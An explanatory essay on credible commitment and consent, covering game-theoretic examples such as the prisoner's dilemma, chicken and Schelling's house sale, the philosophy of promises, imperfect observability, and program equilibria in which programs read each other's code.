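# Credible commitment and consent: can a party bind itself alone, or only with the agreement of those it addresses?

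## What is a commitment, and what could consent add to it?

A commitment is an act by which a person, a firm or a government settles in advance how it will behave later. Much of ordinary life depends on such acts. In *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, Michael (2022) gives the examples of a taxi driver who carries a stranger across town because the stranger is committed to paying at the end of the ride, and a construction worker who turns up all month because she expects her employer to pay her at the end of it. He adds that both accept money only because a central bank is committed to sustaining the currency.

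Economists, political scientists, philosophers and lawyers mean different things by "commitment". On some accounts, a party can commit itself alone. On others, there is no commitment until the addressee (the person or group to whom it is directed, whether or not they agree to it) hears it or agrees to it. Some of this disagreement is only about how to use the word.

### Changing the game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate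 cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, both get a token sentence.

Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Each cell in the table below lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

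| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row's best response is to defect either way, and because the game is symmetric, so is Column's. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

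Talking would not help the two players. As Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, both already know everything about the game. A promise to keep silent does not change the payoffs, so each player still does better by defecting, whatever the other says or intends.

A strategic commitment is an act that changes the payoff table before the other players choose, by removing some of a player's own later options or making them less attractive. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, calls this a manipulation of one's own set of alternatives and allows only two ways of doing it. A player can delete a whole row or column of the table, or reduce the payoff from the choice it wants to avoid. In his examples, one man who cannot resist sweets removes the option of eating them by declining an invitation to a party where they will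 be served. Another authorises his boss to cut his wages by 5% for every extra kilo he gains in a month, so he can still eat what he likes but loses pay if he gains weight. Dafoe and colleagues call the first kind of device "hard" and the second "soft".

A commitment can leave the party that makes it worse off, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose Row deposits a bond and forfeits 3 points of payoff if it defects. Defecting now gives Row 2 if Column cooperates and −2 if Column defects, while cooperating gives it 3 or 0, so Row will cooperate. Column can work this out, and its best response is still to defect. Column then gets 5 and Row gets 0, which is less than the 1 Row would have got from mutual defection without the bond.

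### Taking on an obligation

Philosophers usually mean something else by commitment, which Michael calls commitment "in the strict sense". One person has an obligation to another to do something because she has assured the other that she will do it, the other has acknowledged the assurance, and both are aware of this. Suppose Susie tells Jennifer that she will fetch the children from school, and Jennifer says thank you. Susie is now obligated to go even if she would lose nothing by not going, and her payoffs may be the same as they were before she gave the assurance.

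This is the normative sense of commitment. The resulting obligation is directed, meaning that it is owed to a particular person, who may demand performance. Everyone has a duty not to injure anyone, but Susie owes the school run to Jennifer alone. The man who stays away from the sweets doesn't owe this to anyone, so if he changes his mind and goes to the party, he may have been weak but he has wronged nobody.

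The word "binding" obscures this difference because it has two senses. A commitment binds strategically if the party cannot do otherwise or would lose a lot by doing so, and it binds normatively if doing otherwise would be wrong. A commitment can bind in either sense without binding in the other. In Michael's strict sense, the addressee's acknowledgement is also part of what a commitment is, while Sánchez-Cuenca's definition mentions only the options of the party that commits itself. So someone who asks whether commitments need consent, without saying which sense of commitment they mean, may already be assuming an answer.

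A commitment can be binding without being credible. It is credible when others have good reason to expect the party to carry it out. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window can no longer swerve, so the commitment is binding in the strategic sense. But if the other driver was looking at the radio and didn't see this happen, the commitment is not credible. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* uses "commitment mechanisms" for ways of binding oneself and "commitment ability" for the ability to give others an accurate picture of what one will do.

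A law can be formally binding and still convince nobody. In 1985 the US Congress passed a statute meant to balance the federal budget by 1991, with automatic cuts if spending exceeded income. Sánchez-Cuenca recounts that the act exempted some crucial programmes and triggered cuts only for large deviations. Congress also kept the power to rewrite the schedule, and did so in 1987. The 1991 deficit was $265 billion.

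The opposite case is more common. If someone who loves films says that she will be at the cinema on Friday, everyone believes her, but nothing binds her in either sense. Sánchez-Cuenca would not call this a commitment, since a person who has no incentive to deviate from a plan has no reason to change her own options. His point seems right for the strategic sense, but it does not carry over to the normative sense, because people often promise to do what they would have done anyway and are then obliged to do it.

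### From intention to contract

Everyday language has several words for acts in this neighbourhood, and they differ in who, if anyone, acquires a claim.

An *intention* is a decision that its owner treats as settled. Michael, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, gives the example of Frank, who cannot choose between the cinema and the theatre. Once he decides on the cinema, he can stop weighing the two and look up the metro line. The decision must be fairly stable to be useful to him, but he can reasonably reconsider if the line is closed, and nobody has grounds for complaint if he does.

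In a *public declaration*, the speaker addresses the world at large. For example, a woman announces to her whole office that she will run a marathon in the spring. She doesn't owe it to any particular colleague to run, but she has staked her reputation on it, which is a soft strategic commitment.

A *threat* announces something unwelcome, as when a father tells his son that he will put the phone in a drawer the next time it appears at dinner. The son may well expect his father to do it, but he has no claim to have it done and would be delighted if his father forgot. Game theorists often group threats with promises. *Strategic moves and commitment*, for instance, uses "commitment" only for unconditional moves and calls conditional ones "threats and promises". That is a reasonable way to classify moves in a game, but it hides the fact that only a promise creates an obligation to the person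 addressed.

A *promise* creates an obligation. If Agnes promises Sam that she will collect him from the airport, Sam may then insist that she come or tell her not to bother. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), promissory obligations are peculiar in two ways. People owe them only to those they have promised, and create them at will, apparently just by speaking. Theories of promising differ on how speaking could do that.

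Philosophers dispute whether a *vow*, such as a man's vow after his father's funeral never to smoke again, has an addressee. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas understood vows as promises made to God. The philosopher Alida Liberman treats them as resolutions that allow no exceptions and have no addressee.

A *contract* is an agreement that a court will enforce. Suppose a homeowner and a roofer sign a contract for a new roof by October, with payment on completion. The contract binds them in two senses, because each has an obligation to the other and faces a penalty for backing out.

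Real cases do not always fit one of these words. Michael describes Polly and Pam, who smoke a cigarette together on the balcony every afternoon without ever having agreed to. One day Polly does not appear. Has she broken a commitment? Michael and his colleagues asked people to imagine being Pam and to say how annoyed they would be and whether Polly should apologise. The answers varied with how long the habit had lasted and how much effort Pam had put into it. This is evidence about when people feel that a commitment exists, and it does not settle whether one does. But it counts against the idea that agreement always happens at a definite moment.

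### Alone or together, with conditions or without

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments in two ways. A commitment is *unilateral* if one party can bring it into effect alone, and *multilateral*, or *joint*, if several parties must consent before it takes effect. It is *unconditional* if it fixes what the party will do, and *conditional* if what the party will do depends on events or on what others do.

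| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | A large firm commits itself to a technical standard | A US state commits its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, if enough other states do likewise |
| **Joint** | Two sisters who own a field together sign away the right to build on it | A buyer and a seller sign a contract for payment on delivery |

The top left cell is the easiest to reach, because a party needs only a way to shape its own options. Often it does something that is hard to reverse. This has the most effect when the party is big enough for others to adjust to it, as when a well-known shop signs up early for a new development.

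Dafoe and colleagues consider unilateral conditional commitments much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because the party has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. They are also more powerful. Suppose that Row, instead of depositing its bond, could bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. Column would then choose between a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it would cooperate. This solves the dilemma, whereas the unconditional bond led to Row being exploited. Column has to know about the conditional commitment for it to work, but does not have to agree to anything.

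Dafoe and colleagues use an electoral example, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. They read it as a set of unilateral commitments, each conditional on enough of the others, and observe that such a set can amount to one multilateral, unconditional commitment. This blurs the line between acting alone and acting by agreement. States join without asking each other's permission, but no state's commitment takes effect until enough others have joined, and joining is very much like signing an agreement.

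### Three things that "needs consent" can mean

When people say that a commitment needs consent, they may mean that it needs consent to come into being. The commitment of the driver who throws away the steering wheel requires at most *reception*, meaning that the other driver sees what has happened, whether or not he agrees to it. A promise may also require *acceptance*, in which the addressee agrees in words or by conduct, or the weaker condition of *non-rejection*, in which the addressee could refuse but does not. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can force on an unwilling recipient. If Sam would rather take the bus and says so, then on Darwall's view Agnes has only tried to promise.

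Or they may be talking about how a commitment changes or ends. *Release* means both the act of ending an obligation before it has been performed and the power to do so. In the standard picture of promising, the addressee holds this power, so Sam can release Agnes with a text message, but Agnes cannot release herself, however good her reasons. Michael thinks this picture is too tidy about how people behave, since asking for release can be awkward and so can refusing it, but it is clear enough about who holds the power. A party that has made only a strategic commitment has no one to ask for release. It can get out if it can undo what it did or bear the consequences.

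The demand for consent can also concern the burdens a commitment places on others. Sánchez-Cuenca writes, "Often, you commit yourself in order to commit others." He separates commitments that leave everyone better off from those that benefit their makers at other people's expense. He imagines a religious government that wants shops closed on Sundays and puts the ban in the constitution, which can be changed only by a two-thirds majority and a referendum. The government has bound itself not to do something it had no wish to do. The burden falls on the shopkeepers and on every later government that would have preferred to open the shops. The ban plainly takes effect in his example, but whether they should have had a say is a separate question.

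The three questions can have different answers even in a simple case. Suppose that Agnes promises to lend Sam the family car for a month. It is debatable whether the promise needed Sam's acceptance. On the standard view, only Sam can release her from it. Her husband played no part in making the promise and cannot end it, but he has the strongest complaint about not being asked, because he will have to take the bus to work.

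## Can a player bind itself in a game without the other's agreement?

A player can often bind itself alone, even when the other player strongly wants to prevent it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he repeatedly saw this during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

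Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" gives the example of a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for the house, and the seller knows this. If the buyer merely says that he will pay only $16,000, the seller expects him to give way. So the buyer, without needing the seller's agreement, makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller accepts $16,000 if he prefers that to no sale.

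The buyer has only made some outcomes worse for himself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes commitments, threats and promises alike as a player visibly and irreversibly reducing some of its own payoffs. The other player remains free to choose but now has different expectations.

### Chicken with numbers

The game of chicken shows how much such a move can be worth. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 0.

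| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. So there are two Nash equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability one half, which gives each an average payoff of 2 and leads to a crash one time in four.

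Now the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window while the second watches. The second can get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so he swerves, and the first driver gets 4. The second driver would have preferred that both swerve, but even if he objects, swerving is still his best choice.

If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, both get 0. Schelling describes the same problem among people who bargain by letter and treat a certain oath as absolutely binding. The oath binds the writer on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If each side sends a final offer under oath before receiving the other's, and the offers are incompatible, there is no sale, even though both wanted one. This danger is one reason some people propose that commitments should count only with consent.

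A large enough penalty for swerving can commit a driver to going straight, just as removing the steering wheel does. Suppose the first driver will forfeit half a point if he swerves. Against an opponent who goes straight, he still gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by crashing, so he would swerve, and the opponent knows it. The penalty has to be more than 1 point to change his choice. A smaller one only lowers his payoff when he swerves.

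The power to commit is worth having when no other player has it. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) studies games in which one player commits first, possibly to a lottery over its actions. In almost all such games, this player does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game in which both players choose at once. The player can still hurt itself with a bad commitment, such as committing to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't have to make one.

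### Does the other side have to see it?

A unilateral commitment has to be hard to reverse, and the other player has to know about it. Words are often not enough, because the other player needs evidence that the first is bound. Schelling points out that you can send someone a signed cheque by post, but you can't prove over the telephone that you have signed one.

The addressee can defend against a commitment without refusing anything, by being unreachable. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a shopkeeper he can never find at home. Children avoid a parent's warning glance because a parent who knows the child saw it has to punish disobedience.

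Being unreachable protects a party from a threat only if the person making it knows in advance that the message will not get through. If he believes it has arrived, he may feel obliged to carry out the threat, which harms both. Being unreachable also does not help if he has already bound himself by the time the messenger arrives. It is a much cruder power than a right to refuse, since a shopkeeper who stays away to avoid a racketeer also misses his customers.

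Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the addressee's observation of a commitment eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose a firm builds a big or a small factory, and a rival then decides whether to enter the market. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Rival stays out | Rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Big factory** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
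| **Small factory** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A firm gets a higher payoff from a small factory than from a big one, whether or not a rival enters the market. If both choose at once, the firm builds small, the rival enters, and each gets 2. If the rival sees the factory before deciding whether to enter, the firm builds big, the rival stays out, and the firm gets 3.

If the rival instead relies on a report that is right 99% of the time, the firm cannot be certain to build big in equilibrium. If it were, the rival would expect a big factory, treat a report of "small" as an error, and stay out. The firm could then build small and get 4. The only equilibrium without randomising is still the one in which the firm builds small and the rival enters regardless of the report.

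Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this conclusion depends on excluding randomised choices. As long as the noise is small, the kind of game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to the one under perfect observation. In the factory example, the firm builds a big factory 99% of the time. The rival stays out after a report of "big" and enters about half the time after a report of "small". The rival now has a reason to take the report seriously, because a small factory is possible. The firm gets about 2.98 on average, almost the full 3.

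Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, with any number of players, at least one outcome of the game with perfectly observed commitments almost always survives approximately when a little noise is added to the observations. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found an exception when the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

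Having to pay to observe a commitment creates a similar problem to noise. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader's action, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were invisible. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep to an action that lowers its own payoff. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational.

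Noisy signals seem to affect real people less than they affect the players in Bagwell's model. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a similar game, with signals of different quality, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. This fits the view that people respond to what they see even when it could be a mistake. So a player can make a strategic commitment without the addressee's agreement, but the addressee needs fairly good evidence of the commitment and some reason to pay attention to it.

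The addressee may also observe only part of what the other player does. In security games, a defender chooses at random which targets to guard, and an attacker may watch for a long time to learn how often each is guarded. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, notes that this observation is the usual reason for treating the defender as committed, and asks what happens when the attacker can see only some aspects of the defence.

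### Threats and promises

The commitments discussed so far fix what a player will do. A threat fixes how a player will *react*, and it always concerns something the player would rather not do when the time comes. It does not have to hurt the addressee more than the person making it. Schelling gives the example of someone who threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. Whether you hand it over depends on whether you know he has arranged to have no choice, and the same would be true if he had only threatened to throw his scrambled eggs at you.

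Schelling prefers to define a promise as a commitment that the second party can enforce or release. In the house example, the seller would release the buyer from the bet at once if he could, and ask for $19,000. The buyer's commitment is useful only because the seller cannot release him from it. Schelling says that commitments of this kind are in effect made to a third party, real or fictitious, whereas a promise is made to the other party in the bargain.

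Promises are useful when somebody has to rely on what another person will do later. Textbooks list the "right to be sued" among the privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because a company that nobody can sue cannot convincingly promise to repay a loan, so nobody will lend to it. A kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go has a similar problem. Both men may be desperate for a way to bind the prisoner not to talk, and there may be none.

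The power to promise can also be a liability. Under a compulsory secret ballot, a voter cannot prove how she voted, so she cannot sell her vote, and it is pointless to threaten her with violence unless she votes a certain way.

Schelling admits that the definition does not fit every case. A man holding a bear by the tail would let go if the bear could bind itself not to eat him. The bear could do this by pulling out its own teeth and claws. The man would welcome that, but he could not release the bear from it afterwards. So a commitment may benefit the addressee without giving the addressee any control over it.

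### When one player's commitment is not enough

A player can sometimes bring about cooperation by binding only itself. One of Schelling's simple games can be read as a loan. If there is no loan, both parties get 0. If the lender lends and the borrower repays, both get 1. If the borrower keeps the money, the borrower gets 2 and the lender gets −1. Without a commitment, the lender expects to lose the money and does not lend. If the borrower can bind itself to repay, the lender does better by lending, and both gain. The borrower's commitment is enough because only the borrower is tempted to cheat.

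In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are tempted to defect. With the payoffs used earlier, if Row binds itself to cooperate, Column defects and Row gets nothing. Committing to a lottery does not help Row either. If Row cooperates with probability *p*, Column gets 3*p* on average from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, from defecting. Defecting is better by *p* + 1, which is positive for every *p*, so Column always defects and Row gets 1 − *p* on average. Row's best unconditional commitment is therefore to defect, which gives it the 1 it would have had anyway.

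Throwing away the steering wheel works in the game of chicken because the other driver's best response depends on what the first driver will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, Column's best response is the same whatever Row does, so Row gains nothing by fixing its own action in advance. Row could change Column's choice only by making its own action depend on Column's. If neither player can wait to see what the other does, Schelling observes, only a promise from each player to the other will work.

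### When both players can give up options

In Schelling's examples, the player who wins is usually the one who commits first. Later economists asked what happens if both players can commit at the same time, and if they can rule out some actions without settling on one. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind him can still advance or stay where he is, and a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than 5% can still choose any smaller increase.

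*Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) describes a game of this kind that Ludovic Renou analysed in 2009. The players discard some of their actions in a single round, then choose simultaneously from those that remain. Renou found that every Nash equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains possible, and that other outcomes become possible too. A player can discard the actions that would undermine the credibility of its plans and still keep enough options to deter the other player.

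Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, analyze games in which two players each choose a number from an interval, such as a price or a tax rate. Both players first narrow their intervals, simultaneously and irreversibly, and then choose from what is left. They assume that payoffs vary continuously and that each player's payoff has a single peak in its own number, whatever the other chooses.

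Two shops choose prices between 0 and 1. Each sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus half the other's price, and has no costs. If neither commits, both charge about 0.67 and make a profit of 0.444. If the first shop gives up every price except 0.71 and the second keeps all its options, the second charges about 0.68. The first then makes 0.446 and the second 0.459, so both are better off without any agreement. The shop that did not commit gains more, so each would rather the other committed, unlike in chicken.

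An outcome like this, in which one player leads and the other follows, is always possible in the model. The shops could still do much better together, since each would make 0.5 if both charged 1. Bade and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, commitments of this kind lead to inefficient outcomes, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one player better off and neither worse off. Further rounds of commitment do not help.

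Dutta and Ishii reach a more optimistic result by changing the rules. Making a commitment slightly lowers a player's payoff, and players can keep making commitments over several rounds or give up the right to make more. One of their cases is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but each will go after a hare if he expects the other to do so.

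If commitments cost nothing, both hunters might commit themselves to hares at the same time, and neither would gain by doing anything else. A small cost rules this out, because if one hunter has committed herself to hares, the other will hunt hares anyway and can save the expense. A hunter who expected them both to hunt hares could also pay a little to commit herself to the stag, and the other would then join her. So if she does not commit herself, she probably already expects them to hunt the stag. If the cost is small enough, the model's only equilibrium outcome is that both hunt the stag, and they can reach it without either committing herself.

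Dutta and Ishii do not claim that the option to commit makes outcomes more efficient in every game. It does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player has only two actions. Giving one up is an unconditional commitment, and the other player will defect whichever action is given up.

### Who else has a hold over the committer?

All of this assumes that the players can bind themselves. Schelling thought it remarkable that there is no simple, universal way for people or nations to do this. The methods that exist mostly rely on somebody else.

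One method is to *delegate*. A buyer can send an agent authorized to pay no more than $16,000, at a time when the board that set the limit cannot meet again for months. Union officials can persuade their members that any wage below $2 would be a disgrace, until the officials could not settle for less even if they wanted to. In both cases the negotiators cannot concede, but the board could find a way to meet and raise the limit, and the members could change their minds and accept less.

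Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, treat an agent with irreversible instructions, an advertised price and a computer program as the same general kind of commitment device. A program has the advantage of not getting tired or taking bribes. If its owner publishes the code, others can read what it will do, but they also need to know that the published program is the one that will run and that the owner cannot replace it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers having a trusted third party inspect the code, but notes that an inspector might miss earlier tampering elsewhere. It also suggests using devices so simple that anyone can see how they work. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock.

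A deposit or a bet gives control of the commitment to whoever would collect the money. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to sell for $16,000. The buyer would then win the bet and the third party would get nothing, so the third party has good reason to accept the offer. The buyer could make the bet harder to cancel by betting with many people, or by using a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

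*Reputation* works only if an audience learns both what the party said it would do and what it did. The other side can weaken such a commitment by insisting on secret talks, or by disputing what the commitment meant until the audience can no longer tell whether the party has broken it. Sometimes the other side is itself the audience, as when a country threatens a neighbour it will have to deal with again. The neighbour might like to promise that it will think no less of the country for backing down, but it cannot do so convincingly, so it cannot release the country from its commitment.

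These methods often need the agreement of someone other than the addressee. The third party has to accept the bet, and the agent has to take the job. The buyer has bound himself without the seller's consent by making a contract with someone else.

A driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken makes a very strong commitment because nobody can give the wheel back, but this is a disadvantage if things go wrong. Schelling points out that when a threat has failed to deter but has not yet been carried out, both sides want to undo it. A buyer who committed himself through a bet can at least look for the person who holds it and ask to be released, while two drivers without steering wheels would crash even if both wanted to call off the game.

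## What becomes possible when commitments depend on each other or need acceptance?

Each player in the prisoner's dilemma can get 3 instead of 1 if both bind themselves to the rule "I cooperate if you commit to the same, and otherwise I defect". When both adopt the rule, both cooperate. If Column adopts anything else, Row defects and Column gets at most 1, so Column loses at least 2 by backing out, and the same is true of Row.

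Adopting the rule is also safe, unlike cooperating unconditionally, because a player who adopts it defects against anyone who has not, and so gets at least 1. Cooperation is still not certain, because if neither player expects the other to adopt the rule, neither expects to gain by adopting it, and both may go on defecting.

The words "the same" create a difficulty because they make Row's commitment refer to Column's, which refers back to Row's. It is not obvious that two such commitments settle what either player will do.

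### Commitments that refer to each other

Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both ads, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Likewise, in the prisoner's dilemma, if one player commits to matching the other's move and the other commits to doing the opposite of the first player's move, no outcome fits both commitments. If both commit to matching each other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and nothing determines which.

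In 1971 the game theorist Nigel Howard tried to avoid such circles with an endless hierarchy of rules. At the lowest level a player chooses an action, at the next a rule for responding to the other's action, then a rule for responding to rules, and so on. Kalai and colleagues think such hierarchies have been of little use in applications. Their simpler proposal lets a commitment depend on the other player's commitment but not on that player's eventual action. A newspaper could apply this to the shops by requiring every ad to contain a posted price and a rule for responding to a competitor's *posted* price. If both shops post $500 with a rule to charge $50 less than the other's posted price, both charge $450.

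In their other example, a divorcing husband and wife are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each can be cooperative or aggressive, and each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know one another's types and charge very little, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other spouse does the same. Both spouses then get the cooperative outcome without negotiating with each other.

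Cooperation between the parties may harm other people. A seller's offer to match any competitor's price stops competitors from winning customers by cutting their prices, though it sounds generous to customers. Kalai and colleagues cite two 1986 papers on markets with a few sellers, in which such offers make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, so customers pay more. The sellers can do this without anyone's consent.

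### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program that can read the other programs and chooses an action for the player. He takes from John von Neumann the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file. His program for the prisoner's dilemma compares its own file with the other player's, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects.

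This avoids the circle because the program does not have to work out what the other program will do. Tennenholtz also allows only programs without loops, so every program stops. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. If both players submit the program just described, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

The method works in other games and with any number of players. A player's *threat point* is the most it can get when all the others do their best to keep its payoff low. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. Tennenholtz's general program plays its part in a chosen plan if all the submitted programs are identical. If one player has submitted a different program, the general program holds that player down to its threat point. He proves that the players can reach any plan this way if it gives each of them at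 least its threat point.

Comparing files is a crude test, because one extra blank line makes two programs different. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that devices that rely on this test cannot cooperate with devices that would make the same decisions but are written differently. Two players who both decided to cooperate but wrote their programs separately would both defect.

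A program could instead run the other player's program and copy its move. If both players submit such a program, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever finishes. One remedy is for the program to cooperate 1% of the time without running anything. The chain of simulations then eventually reaches a program that cooperates, and every earlier program in the chain copies it. Against this program, a player whose program always defects gets 5 with probability 1% and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, which is much less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

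*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs that simulate each other cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they have access to the same random numbers. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, so they can cooperate with programs whose text is different from their own.

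### The commitment folk theorem

A folk theorem describes the range of outcomes that can be equilibria. The best-known ones concern repeated games, in which patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, because they can punish anyone who deviates. Kalai and colleagues prove a similar theorem for two-player games that are played only once. They construct a set of commitment devices, and each player chooses one. Every outcome that gives both players at least their threat points, including those that depend on a lottery, is an equilibrium of this game of choosing devices.

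The devices are also *voluntary*, meaning that each player can still take any action unconditionally, and that the other player's device can then react to the lack of a commitment but not to the action chosen.

To see why lotteries matter, consider two firms that can each enter a market.

| | Second firm enters | Second firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm enters** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **First firm stays out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

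Each firm can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by entering. If the firms tossed a coin and let the winner enter alone, each would get 5 on average. But Tennenholtz's theorem covers only programs that randomise independently. If such programs treat the firms equally, they do best by each entering with probability 5/9. Each firm then gets only about 2.78 on average, because sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does.

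The proof by Kalai and colleagues relies on a coin toss that neither player can rig. Each player's device contains a plan, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. In the market example, the first firm might enter alone if the result is below 0.5, and the second firm otherwise. As long as one firm picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever number the other picks, so neither firm gains by choosing a particular number.

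If the plans differ, or if one player does not commit, both players take their fallback actions. In the equilibrium, each player's fallback action limits the other to its threat point. A firm that names a different plan, or none, therefore gets at most 1, while a firm that names the coin toss gets 5.

The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, and some of them are very unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players could name a plan under which Column always cooperates while Row cooperates a third of the time and defects the rest. On average, Row would get about 4.33 and Column would get 1. Column has no reason to back out, since it would still get no more than 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

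"Voluntary" is also a weaker condition than it sounds. It lets a player decline to commit, but it doesn't stop the other player from committing to punish anyone who declines. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers who cannot commit may each swerve half the time and get 2 on average. With the devices, the first driver can bind himself to going straight unless the second names the same plan. If she declines to commit, she can now get at most 1, by swerving.

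Conditional commitments can also help when one side knows something that the other does not. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong. Inspectors would confirm this, but they would also discover the army's weak point, which the other country could then attack. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out and the war happens. They propose commitment devices that disclose information only to a player whose own device meets certain conditions. The country could open its bases only to a rival bound not to exploit what it learns. With such devices, the players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what it would get if the others punished it.

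### Have the players agreed to anything?

Kalai and colleagues distinguish their commitments from contracts because each player makes its own commitment, which takes less communication than agreeing on one document. But they concede that the players need a lot of coordination to do better than their threat points, since both must name exactly the same plan. They suggest a default plan, such as the one with the highest total payoff, which a player could choose without spelling it out.

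Naming the same plan is much like signing it, as with the states that join the popular-vote compact. Row's device carries out the plan only if Column names it too, and Column can decline. If the fallback is what Row would have done anyway, as in the prisoner's dilemma, two matching conditional commitments have the same effect on behaviour as a contract that both must sign.

In the game of chicken, conditional commitments differ from an ordinary contract that both drivers must sign. If one driver refuses to sign a contract, both remain free to drive as they like, whereas the other driver's conditional commitment can make refusal harmful to that driver. People who have signed a contract can also usually cancel it by agreement, but two drivers with irreversible devices cannot. The theorem also doesn't imply that either driver has promised the other anything or would wrong the other by tampering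 with the device.

### Separate commitments and the right to refuse

Two players can also narrow their own options without making their commitments depend on each other, as in Bade and colleagues' model of bilateral commitment. Their main theorem shows that the players gain little from elaborate restrictions, because any outcome they can reach by narrowing their options they can also reach if one player keeps only one option and the other gives up only the options above, or only those below, its best response to that one.

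Bade and colleagues apply the model to tax treaties. No international authority can punish a country that breaks such a treaty, and many treaties specify a range of permitted tax rates instead of a single rate. In their model, two countries can moderate a race to the bottom by restricting their own rates. Conditional commitments can do better because a country that undercuts the other loses the benefit of the other's restraint.

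As Bade and colleagues report, the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) studied players who can each bind themselves to pay the others, depending on what everyone does. With two players, these promises may still not lead to efficient actions. One reason is that a player can undo the other's commitment by promising to send the money back, and nobody in the model can refuse a payment.

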